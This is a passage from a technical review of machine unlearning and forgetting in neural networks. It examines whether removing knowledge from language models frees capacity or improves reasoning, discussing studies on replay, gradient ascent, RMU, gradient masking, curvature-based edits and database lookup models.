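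Forgetting can also help a network learn the same task better. In *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (2022), Zhou and colleagues alternated between damaging a network's knowledge and retraining it on the same data. One of their methods reset the later layers of an image classifier to random values and kept the early layers. On small datasets, repeating this gave better accuracy on new images than training without interruption for the same total time.

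They suggest that the damage removes undesirable information more than useful features, and that retraining strengthens features that are repeatedly useful. Since the network relearns the same task from the same examples, the method doesn't free storage for anything else. It changes which solution training reaches, so its success is weak evidence that the original network lacked capacity.

### A small language model with no room left

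Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, looked for the point where a language model can't learn something new without losing something old. First they trained small models on different mixtures of English and Spanish text until the models stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. These models learned both languages from the start, so the result can't be due to one language later overwriting the other.

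They then further trained models that had learned mainly from English text on Spanish. To preserve their English, they penalized the models when their predictions on English text moved away from those of the original model. This is a form of replay, which means including old material while training on new material.

The experiment compared two models of 6 million parameters. One was originally trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the other on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. With the penalty, the first improved on Spanish without getting worse on English. The second could improve on Spanish only by getting worse on English, and the strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of this size can store only about 12 million bits.

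Further experiments showed the same pattern. Models of the same size forgot more if they had originally been trained for longer, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same original loss. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 passes through the data.

Replay reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did. When Marek and colleagues trained models of many sizes on general web text and then on mathematics, a fixed penalty removed most of the forgetting, far more than using a larger model did. The replay text doesn't have to come from the original training data, because a language model can generate suitable text. In a test with four arithmetic and sorting tasks, a model of 2 million parameters lost each earlier task under ordinary training but kept all four when it was trained with replay text it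 had generated. Learning the new task therefore did not require most of the forgetting in these experiments.

The saturated models are the best evidence that old and new knowledge can compete for room in a trained language model. Even so, with a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish without a separate unlearning step, because ordinary training overwrote as much English as necessary. Deliberate forgetting would be more useful if a saturated model had to lose a chosen part of its knowledge and keep the rest while learning something new, a case Marek and colleagues did not test.

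It is also unclear how many models in use are saturated. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, beyond the 17,000 in their experiment. But nearly all their own models had 46 million parameters or fewer, and they judged capacity from model size and loss without measuring the information stored. The same number of tokens per parameter may therefore not fill a larger model to the same extent.

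### Room to store and ability to learn

A trained network can learn a new task poorly because it lacks room or because its earlier training has made it harder to train. We can tell which by letting it forget everything else and comparing it with a new network of the same size. If it only lacked room, it should do about as well as the new network, since it can overwrite what it knew. If it still does worse, its earlier training is the problem. Sager and colleagues' networks, which were first trained on addition, had this problem when they learned multiplication.

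The problem can become severe over a long series of tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two kinds of image, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. The network never had to remember earlier pairs, but its accuracy on new ones still fell. In one setting, it dropped from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a linear network.

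As the tasks went on, more of the neurons became inactive and the weights grew larger. Dohare and colleagues kept the network trainable by continually resetting a small number of its least useful neurons to random starting weights. The resets worked by giving the network neurons that could respond to training again. They removed hardly any knowledge, because the neurons that were reset had contributed little.

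Loss of trainability may explain part of what Marek and colleagues observed. They trained models of the same size to the same loss on English, using different learning rates, which set how much each update changes the weights. After the models had learned Spanish equally well, those trained on English at higher learning rates had forgotten less English. Neither size nor loss can explain this difference. In 2025, Springer and colleagues found that a language model could perform worse after fine-tuning if its original training had lasted longer. They attributed this to weights that had become more sensitive to any change, which would make a heavily trained model forget more even if it had spare capacity.

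Kim and colleagues, also in 2025, measured how widely language models use their neurons. They treated each neuron in an MLP layer as a source of stored knowledge and its average activation as a measure of how much the model uses it. They called the entropy of these averages the model's "knowledge entropy". A model that used 1,000 neurons equally and no others would have an entropy of about 10 bits, while one that used only 100 equally would have 6.6 bits.

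Knowledge entropy fell steadily during training, and models with lower entropy learned fewer new facts and forgot more old ones. Other changes during training could explain this correlation. But when Kim and colleagues made the inactive neurons more active, the models learned and retained more. These models had spare neurons that they were not using for new knowledge. If unlearning only silences more neurons, it could leave such a model no better at learning than before.

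## What else is damaged when knowledge is removed

Removing knowledge can improve a network only if the benefit of the freed capacity outweighs the damage to the remaining knowledge. Some damage is likely when the removed and remaining knowledge share weights or directions, because changing a shared weight affects everything that uses it. Researchers call the degree of sharing between two bodies of knowledge their entanglement.

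To measure the damage, unlearning experiments test the model on a forget set, which contains the knowledge it should lose, and a retain set, which contains knowledge it should keep. A good method raises the model's error on the forget set but not on the retain set.

### Gradient ascent and overlapping directions

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent. It reverses ordinary training by changing the weights in the direction that raises, rather than lowers, the error on the forget set.

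A linear model shows why removing some knowledge affects other knowledge. The model's prediction for an example x is θ · x, where θ contains the weights. The gradient of the squared error on a forgotten example x_f points along x_f, so every step adds a multiple of x_f to the weights. This changes the prediction for a retained example x_q in proportion to x_q · x_f. If both examples have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, shifting the forgotten prediction by 1 shifts the retained one by 0.6. If the retained prediction was right before, its squared error is now 0.36. With a dot product of 0.1, the error would be 0.01.

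Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared unlearned models with models retrained from scratch without the forgotten examples. This is a fairer reference than the original model because retraining can also make related predictions worse. For linear regression, they proved that gradient ascent adds an error to each retained example proportional to its squared dot product with the forgotten one, apart from a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Similarly, when they unlearned the digit 9 in a handwritten-digit classifier, the digits with representations closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy.

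Squared dot products also appear in the formula for feature capacity. If all directions have length 1, a feature's squared dot products with the other features add up to 1/C − 1, where C is its capacity, or share of a dimension. The total is 0 for a feature with a whole dimension, 1 for a feature with half a dimension and 9 for a feature with a tenth. If each example contains a single feature, using gradient ascent to remove a feature from a linear model therefore does the most damage to other features when the removed feature has a small share of a dimension, which is also when its removal frees the least room.

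A feature can involve more neurons without having a larger total squared overlap with other features. In the earlier example with five features on four neurons, the fifth feature's total was the same whether it used all four neurons or only the first. Unlearning it would slightly damage each of the other four features if it were spread across all the neurons, but would damage the first feature as much as the fifth if it used only the first neuron.

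Most methods try to limit the damage by also training on the retain set, but this mainly repairs what the retain set covers. Dolgova and Stich analysed this approach combined with random labelling, which trains the model to give random answers on the forget set. If training includes all the retained examples and continues for long enough, the model's predictions on them can match those of the retrained model. Predictions on a new example can still be wrong if the example's representation lies partly along the directions of the forgotten examples, because the random answers have influenced the weights there. Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the random answers with those of a small model trained on the retained examples closest to the forget set. In an image classifier, this brought the predictions substantially closer to those of a retrained model.

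Sometimes no small change to the weights can achieve enough forgetting without any damage. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for when this happens at each step of unlearning. In the extreme case, the forget set and the retain set are identical, so any forgetting also damages performance on the retain set. Damage is also more likely to be unavoidable when each step must achieve more forgetting.

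### Overlap and damage in language models

Studies of larger language models have found the same relationship between overlap and damage. *GONE* (2026) sorted retained facts by how similar their representations were to those of the forgotten facts. After unlearning in Llama-3 and Mistral-7B, the probability of a correct answer differed by about 10% between the most and least similar quarters. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found that answers changed more for retained examples closer to the forget set.

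Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, compared removing overlapping entities with removing random ones in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The entities were named things such as people and medical terms. Two entities counted as overlapping if their representations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in some layer, after correcting for patterns common to all the entities. Another language model graded answers about each entity from 0 to 1.

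Removing entities that overlapped with a chosen group, without targeting the group itself, lowered the group's average score by 0.331. Removing the same number of random entities lowered it by 0.052. Removing the overlapping entities lowered the scores of unrelated entities by 0.082, so most of the damage was local.

The comparison matched the number of entities removed but not how thoroughly the models forgot them, which could account for part of the difference. Li and colleagues attribute the damage to superposition. But two entities can also have similar representations because they share properties, which Olah calls composition. Either kind of sharing makes it difficult to remove one entity without damaging the other, but only superposition implies that the entities were competing for capacity.

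### Suppressing knowledge without deleting it

Changing a bias can suppress a feature while its direction stays in place (discussed in the section on feature capacity). Knowledge in the weights can survive in the same way. For example, if a ReLU neuron detects whether four on-off inputs are all on, lowering its bias far enough keeps it from activating but doesn't change the four weights that define the combination.

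This is suppression, whereas deletion removes or overwrites the information in the weights. Suppression frees no storage. It could reduce interference if the feature stops being active, but not if the feature stays active and is only blocked from affecting the output.

The difference is hard to see in a language model because nobody can read its knowledge directly from its weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks whose knowledge can be read this way. Each network learned to tell whether an input satisfied at least one of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". In the first layer, "positive" neurons detect particular clauses, and "negative" neurons correct false detections. A clause is visible as a group of large weights.

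The team used three methods to remove one or two clauses while trying to preserve the rest. The first was gradient ascent. The second used a task vector, the change in weights produced by further training that strengthens the network's knowledge of a clause. Subtracting it from the original weights should weaken that knowledge. The third, distillation, trained a new network with random starting weights to imitate the old one on data without the target clause.

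They then trained the networks further and counted the epochs until the networks detected the target clause at least 80% of the time. The table gives results for clauses with no variables in common. A cosine distance of 0 means the weights for a clause have the same direction as before, and a distance of 1 means the new direction is perpendicular to the old one.

| Method | Cosine distance from original, positive neurons | Epochs to recover, trained on target clause | Epochs to recover, trained on all clauses | Epochs to recover, trained on other clauses only | Share not recovered, trained on other clauses only |
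|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | Never | Never | 100% |

The epoch counts are medians for the networks that recovered within the 60-epoch limit. Gradient ascent and task vectors left the encoding of the clauses almost unchanged. The networks often detected the target clause again after training that never included it.

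Kodama and colleagues also compared the direction in which this further training moved the weights with the direction in which unlearning had moved them. After unlearning with task vectors, an average of between 91% and 100% of the movement was along the same line. For a random change to a clause's four weights, the figure would typically be about 50%. The measure does not distinguish moving back from moving further away, but the recovery of the clause suggests that the weights moved back.

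For the distilled networks, a distance near 1 is weak evidence of deletion, because a new network could encode the same clause with different neurons and the distance would still be large. Their failure to recover is better evidence, since they did not learn to detect the target clause within 60 epochs even when the further training covered all the clauses. This failure also suggests that a network without some piece of knowledge doesn't necessarily have usable room for it. Kodama and colleagues think the new encoding could not easily accommodate another clause.

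Larger models show signs of both suppression and deeper damage. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that language models were better at recalling facts with many strong connections to other facts. After a form of gradient ascent, the most connected facts were the least likely to survive, presumably because the steps used to remove one fact repeatedly changed weights that other facts used. After another method, which overrides the model's answers, the connected facts were still easier to recall, though the relationship was weaker, suggesting that this method left the original pathways in place.

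Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, also leaves much of a model unchanged. It trains one layer's activations to move towards a random direction on the forget set, which disrupts the later layers, and to stay where they were on the retain set. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to remove biology knowledge from a language model by changing the MLP weights in only three of its 16 layers. After 50 steps of further training on text that was half biology, the model was as good at biology as it had been before unlearning.

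### Training chosen parameters to hold one topic

Shilov and colleagues compared RMU with their own method, selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for one topic during the original training so that knowledge of that topic can be removed later. In their main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text, and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons.

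The method treats three groups of text differently:

- For biology articles, the whole network makes the prediction, but training changes only the reserved parameters.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, training sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For the remaining articles, training proceeds as usual and can change all the parameters.

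Setting the reserved parameters to zero after training removes most of the model's knowledge of biology. The method can also work with unlabelled biology text. Once the reserved parameters specialise in biology, they contribute more to predictions about it, so training on this text mainly changes them too.

Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by removing Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one test, they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled when training a 64-million-parameter model. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage decreased as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

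The Wikipedia experiment compared masking with two ways of filtering biology out of the training data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models saw more of the remaining text.

The team compared the losses by working out how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach each one. A 38% penalty means an ordinary model could do as well with 38% less compute.

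| Test text | Gradient masking, after removal | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General topics | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, but damaged related knowledge much more than the weak filter did. The strict filter damaged related knowledge the most, because it removed the articles on those topics. Even the weak filter had a penalty of 7% on related topics, so biology articles had helped the model learn those topics. The general penalty for masking is 5% in one part of the analysis and 6% in another.

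The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general topics, as we would expect if leaving out biology had freed capacity. Shilov and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra general text. With the weak filter, the model trained on about 4% more of everything except biology. On their scaling curve, a 10% increase in compute corresponds to about 5% more text and a 5% larger model. The extra text may therefore explain only part of the gain. Less competition for capacity could explain the rest, but so could errors in the scaling curve, which they fitted to only four models.

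Masking seems to delete knowledge more thoroughly than RMU does. The masked model needed 350 steps of further training to regain the ordinary model's performance on biology. The strictly filtered model also needed 350, and the weakly filtered one needed 325. In a fairer comparison with filtered models that were no better on general topics, masking was about as durable as the weak filter. The masked model regained biology faster at first, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial.

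Reserving so few parameters also made the model worse at biology even before they were removed, with a penalty of 85%. In another version, the team reserved four times as many neurons and also let biology articles change the embeddings and the MLP output weights. The penalty was then 30% before removal and 88% afterwards. An ordinary model's knowledge of biology therefore probably relies on many parameters that other topics use too. Much of what those parameters contribute could be general knowledge of language, so they may not all need to be reserved for biology.

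### Unlearning in more and less entangled models

If shared structure causes the damage, unlearning should be easier in a model with less shared structure. Earlier studies tested this by changing the data or the unlearning method, which could affect the damage in other ways. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) changed the model instead.

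The researchers trained six language models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking to separate biology from other topics to different degrees. One model was trained normally throughout, and the others used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. The researchers did not delete the reserved parameters afterwards, and the unlearning methods used no information about them.

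By all three measures, final-layer activations for biology articles were less entangled with those for other articles in models with more masking. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also became more distinct from the remaining topics, but the change was only a quarter to a third as large.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the error on biology, especially for tokens that the model predicts confidently, while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third method was RMU. They tested each method at four to six settings and ran each setting five times.

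The researchers compared the models at the point where unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4, which means the probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third on average (geometric mean). The table compares the damage in the ordinary model with that in the least entangled models.

| Unlearning method | Damage to retained topics | Damage to topics related to biology |
|---|---|---|
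| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Lower on average, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the ordinary model was damaged most at every level of forgetting. With weight divergence regularisation, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. This method doesn't use the forget set to decide which weights to change, so entanglement may matter less. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so the fourfold difference is between small numbers. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the least entangled models, although it was still among the more entangled by the three measures.

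Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking could have changed other properties of the models along with entanglement. One such property could be where the knowledge is stored. Masking concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters, and those might be easier for unlearning methods to change, even if the methods aren't given their location.

The models may also have differed in how much biology they knew before removal. With the same reserved parameters, Shilov and colleagues' fully masked model was much worse at biology before anything was removed. Wybitul and colleagues measured changes from each model's own starting loss, but a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgetting in a model that knew less to begin with. A control model with equally weak biology and ordinary entanglement would help separate the effect of knowing less from the effect of entanglement. The experiment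 is still the most direct evidence that shared structure contributes to the damage.

### Skills that depend on the same neurons

Sharing can also be useful, because one skill may depend on another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with small networks that had to decide whether an odd or even number of chosen input bits were on. Four basic tasks each used their own group of four bits, and a fifth, composite task used all 16.

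Of 40 networks with two hidden layers, 27 learned the composite task when the training data included all five tasks, but none did when it contained only the composite task, even after 2 billion examples. This is probably because a network first learns whether the count in each group is odd or even, and then combines the four results. Without the basic tasks, it has to learn a rule about 16 bits at once. Networks with a single hidden layer, which leaves less opportunity to build on earlier results, learned the composite task less often and much more slowly.

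Leaving the basic tasks out of the training data would free capacity, but the network would fail to learn the composite task. Deleting a basic task after training could also damage the composite task if the network still uses the intermediate result. Michaud and colleagues describe their task as contrived, and it isn't clear how often skills in language models depend on each other this strongly.

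They also tested whether pruning could separate two composite tasks that had no bits in common. For each neuron, they measured how much its removal changed the error on the task they wanted to keep. They removed the least important neurons first, then briefly retrained the network on that task. In many networks, even the heaviest pruning that preserved the kept task left enough of the other task for the network to recover some performance on it. In others, pruning removed the other task completely. The outcome depended on the network's width and its random starting weights, which suggests that tasks can share neurons but don't have to.

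A penalty called group lasso separated the tasks more reliably. It adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, so it favours using fewer neurons. Two neurons with weight vectors of length 1 have a penalty of 2, while one neuron with a vector of length √2 has a penalty of 1.41. An ordinary penalty on squared weights is 2 in both cases. After training the network on the first task with group lasso, the researchers could remove more neurons without losing that task, and could no longer recover the second task at any level of pruning. However, separating the tasks took further training, and the network had to perform only one of them afterwards.

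Michaud and colleagues tried to strip the language model Llama-3.2-1B of everything except its ability to predict Python code. After some further training, removing the neurons that seemed least important for Python worked no better than removing neurons at random. This suggests that the model has no separate group of Python neurons, or at least none that their importance scores could identify. A more sophisticated pruning method might do better. They did not measure what else the pruned models could still do, so the experiment doesn't show how much other knowledge the pruning removed.

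### Neurons left empty by removal

Of these methods, selective gradient masking most clearly leaves part of a language model empty. Removing biology from the Wikipedia model sets 1,024 neurons and 16 attention heads to zero. Shilov and colleagues trained the model further to measure how quickly it relearned biology, but did not test whether it could use the empty parameters for other topics. Neurons whose weights are all zero would probably need small random weights before ordinary training could use them, as in the quadratic model from the section on feature capacity.

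A direct test could start with three copies of the masked model. The first would have its biology parameters replaced with random weights. The second would stay unchanged, and the third would keep its biology parameters and gain as many new neurons and attention heads as were replaced in the first. All three would then train on the same general text. If the first copy improved more than the second, the replaced parameters would have been useful for other topics. If the third improved as much as the first, the gain would have come from adding fresh parameters, and removing biology would have been unnecessary.

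Wybitul and colleagues' results can't show whether removing knowledge frees capacity, because they measured only how much other knowledge the models lost during unlearning. The least entangled models lost less but still lost some, and the researchers did not train them further to see whether they could learn more.

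## Whether language models improve when knowledge is removed or left out

Some damage would be worth accepting if losing facts made a language model better at reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known case for removing knowledge in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* quotes his suggestion that AI agents might do better with less knowledge, and that researchers should find ways to remove some of it and keep a "cognitive core". Karpathy has described such a core as a model with a few billion parameters that trades as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for capability.

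This proposal combines two hypotheses. The capacity hypothesis is that facts take up room the model could use for reasoning. The recall hypothesis is that a model with many memorised answers tends to repeat them when it should work something out. Karpathy's example in the interview is about recall. He had written an unusual routine for combining the results from eight processors, and coding agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component that most code on the internet uses.

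If removing knowledge helps by freeing capacity, the model should improve only after further training uses that capacity, and the benefit should depend on how much information was removed and how full the model was before. If it helps by preventing misleading recall, removing a few memories could improve the model immediately, even if it had plenty of room, but mainly on tasks where the usual answer is wrong.

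### What would count as evidence

A model can improve after losing knowledge for reasons other than freed capacity. If developers leave out a tenth of the training text but train for the same number of steps, the model trains on about 11% more of the remaining text, which could itself improve the model. If they instead train on the remaining text only once, the model gets 10% less training. No single comparison can match both the compute and the amount of remaining text, so the safest approach is to run one comparison that matches each.

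When the removal involves training, researchers also need a control model that gets the same extra training without having any knowledge removed. Fine-tuning can, for example, change how a model formats its answers, which may improve its scores.

If an experiment removes knowledge by deleting weights, the control network should lose the same number of randomly chosen weights, because pruning sometimes improves a network by simplifying it, regardless of what the deleted weights contained.

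Finally, the gain has to appear on tasks unrelated to the removed knowledge. If a model has learned false statements about chemistry, deleting them should improve its answers about chemistry, but this would not show that the statements had used capacity needed for anything else.

### Removing weights that support memorised text

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove memorised text without needing a list of it. The method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction.

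If a model has memorised a passage, a small change to the relevant weights can ruin its recall, so the loss on that passage is sharply curved. But different passages depend on different directions in weight space. Suppose the loss on each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other passage uses, and 1 along a direction that they all use. Averaged over the passages, the curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1 along each private direction and 1 along the shared one. Directions with low average curvature are therefore most likely to support memorised text.

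A model with billions of weights has far too many directions to measure separately, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, they recorded the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, using about 20 million tokens of text. They then calculated the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ, which they call A and G. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, then W is a sum of pieces

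Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ,

and the curvature along each piece is approximately λᵢμⱼ.

The edit keeps the pieces with the highest curvature, just enough of them to reach a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. If G had eigenvalues 3 and 1 and A had eigenvalues 2 and 1, the four curvatures would be 6, 3, 2 and 1. With a share of 60%, the edit would keep the first two pieces, which account for 9 of the total 12, and remove the other two.

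Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. In each of these layers, they kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Memorised historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
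| Perplexity on other text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Average of 27 varied reasoning tasks | 49.9% | 47.5% |
| Trivia questions with a relevant page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Mathematical word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |

The method did not use the quotations to choose the edit, so it finds something that memorised passages have in common. An older unlearning method, which needs a list of passages to forget, suppressed the training passages almost as well but left 60% of the quotations intact.

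The edited model was worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options, rose by 20%.

The improvement on true-or-false expressions is the result that best fits Karpathy's proposal. Every score on this test is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests that it has 250 questions and that the model answered 12 more correctly. Across the 27 reasoning tasks in the table, including this one, the model improved on five, stayed the same on four and got worse on 18. The largest declines were in arithmetic and counting objects, but even without those two tasks, the average fell by about one point. With so many tasks, we should expect a few to improve by chance.

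Merullo and colleagues emphasise that the model kept most of its logical reasoning while losing much of its recall. It scored between 95% and 106% of its original level on their main logic tests, compared with 74% to 86% on recalling facts from memory. This is good evidence that the two depend on partly different weights, but not that reasoning improves when recall gets worse.

The edit also didn't fully separate facts from reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that such errors may occur because the model memorised sums, or because it calculates with precise mechanisms that few other inputs use. Both would have low average curvature, so the edit would remove either one.

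Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but barely changed on the largest city in a country. This makes sense if the model uses the weights for common facts on enough inputs to give those weights a high average curvature.

The edited model was not trained further, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have used the freed capacity. It is a better test of the recall hypothesis. If memorised answers had been interfering, the edited model should have done better when the prompt contained the relevant text. Instead, it kept 93% to 99% of its original scores on such tasks.

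### When deleting memories does help

Merullo and colleagues also edited an image classifier, and it did improve. They had trained it with random labels on 10% of the images, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

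An alternative edit removed the components that contribute least to each weight matrix, regardless of their curvature. It suppressed the wrong labels equally well, but accuracy on new images rose only to 67.8%. The larger gain therefore depended on which parts of the weights were removed.

Since the classifier had no further training, freed capacity can't explain the improvement. The classifier had apparently learned a general rule that would have given the right answer for most of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels overrode it. Spurious states cause a similar problem in Hopfield networks.

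This is the clearest support for the recall hypothesis, but the memories were deliberately false and the gain was on the task they had corrupted. An otherwise similar classifier trained only on correct labels reached 77.2%. The edit closed a little under half of the gap between the corrupted classifier and this one, so keeping the errors out of the training data would have worked better.

The language-model experiments did not include a control with random removal. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) includes one for a different method, which removes attention heads that matter little for a chosen benchmark. Removing random heads from GPT-2-XL sometimes suppressed more memorised text than this guided removal. In one comparison, the model could still reproduce 330 memorised sequences after random removal and 473 after guided removal. But random removal raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text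 from 10 to 147.

Losing more memorised text clearly did not make that model better. Guided removal kept its language ability largely intact, but the same benchmark was used to choose the heads and to measure success. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports that pruning Pythia models similarly reduced recitation, and that pruning their attention layers noticeably raised perplexity.

### Training a model to look facts up

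The capacity hypothesis is easier to test if the model never learns the facts. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) trained models to look up facts in a database instead of storing them in their weights. They say this "frees up model capacity".

They began with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and used a language model to mark facts about people, places and other named things. In the marked text, a sentence about Napoleon's birth contains a database query with the entries "Napoleon" and "Birth Date", followed by the answer. Training ignores the model's errors on that answer, so it doesn't push the weights to store it. When the sentence then gives the date, the model can copy it from the query result.

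The team compared these lookup models with ordinary models of the same size and design, trained on the same text without the queries. The largest model had 382 million parameters.

| Test | Ordinary model | Lookup model | Lookup model without its database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new Wikipedia text | 7.7 | 6.3 | – |
| Correct statements in written biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Completing factual sentences | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
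| Questions about obscure subjects | 22.7% | 50.8% | – |

The lookup model gave more correct facts because it could look them up in a database of 54.6 million. Without the database, it completed fewer factual sentences correctly than the ordinary model. This suggests that its weights stored fewer facts, although a model trained to rely on queries might do badly for other reasons when it can't make them.

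The database could also explain the lower perplexity, though that looks like better evidence for the capacity hypothesis. An ordinary model has to predict Napoleon's date of birth from memory, while the lookup model can copy it from the database. Zhao and colleagues also calculated a version of perplexity that counts the difficulty of writing the queries but not of predicting the answers, and the lookup model scored 6.1.

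The difference between 7.7 and 6.1 is about 0.34 bits per token. If one token in ten belonged to a fact in the database, saving an average of 3.4 bits on each of those tokens would account for the whole difference. By comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li's invented birth dates took 16 bits each to specify. We would need to compare the models on the remaining words to see whether the lookup model had become better at anything else.

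Five standard tests of language understanding come closer to this comparison, and the lookup models did about as well on them as the ordinary models. The researchers also varied the share of marked facts they moved to the database, from none to all. With larger shares, the models were more accurate about facts and had lower perplexity, but their language understanding stayed about the same.

This is the most relevant comparison for the capacity hypothesis because the models had the same size and source text, and the tests did not mainly concern the missing facts. The queries lengthened the training text, so the compute was not exactly equal, but any extra training should have favoured the lookup models, which still showed no general improvement.

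A larger effect may have been hard to detect, because average scores on the language tests were only about 35% to 45%. The ordinary models may also have used little storage for the missing facts. A fact that occurs once in the corpus appears only eight times in eight passes through it, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 exposures per fact to store even 1 bit per parameter.

Deleting facts from the database does avoid damaging the model's other knowledge. Zhao and colleagues tested this with facts about invented authors. When they deleted the entries for 5% of the data, the model lost those facts without getting worse at the others. Deleting entries frees no room in the weights, however, because the facts were never stored there.

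### Forgetting fifteen facts

Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) propose in *Digital Metabolism* that a model must forget facts to develop a "pure neural logic core". They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, by making it forget which countries 15 cities are in.

They trained a linear probe to identify each fact from the activations of a later layer, and at the same time trained the model to make the probe fail. Other loss terms penalised the model for naming the right country from memory, rewarded it for naming it when the prompt contained the answer, and kept its outputs close to the original model's.

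The model's accuracy without help fell from 100% to 0%, and the probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, which is chance level for 15 options. A control model, trained only to answer from the supplied text, still recalled 95% of the facts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the information could survive in other layers or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Their evidence that reasoning had improved is the model's output on two problems from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They report no accuracy score. The trained model divided its work into numbered steps, while the original model's answers were less structured. The original model had already answered the first problem correctly.

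The comparison also leaves out the control model. Peng and colleagues checked the trained model's answers against the original model's, so any further training could have produced the numbered steps. They describe the link as a correlation and note that the term meant to keep outputs close to the original might have made the answers longer.

Freed storage is a very unlikely explanation. Picking one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so the 15 facts amount to about 115 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store about a billion bits, so forgetting the facts would free roughly a ten-millionth of its capacity.

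When the prompt contained the answer, the trained model directed about 70% of its attention in one layer to the relevant word, compared with less than 10% for the control model. But both models answered every such question correctly, so the extra attention did not improve accuracy.

Peng and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that removing knowledge should do little harm to reasoning. If the gradients for recalling facts and for reasoning are nearly perpendicular, a small update that changes recall should hardly affect reasoning, for better or worse, so the argument gives no reason to expect reasoning to improve. They measured a cosine similarity of 0.11 between the gradients for recalling facts and for answering from supplied text, but did not measure it for mathematics.

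### Leaving a topic out of the training data

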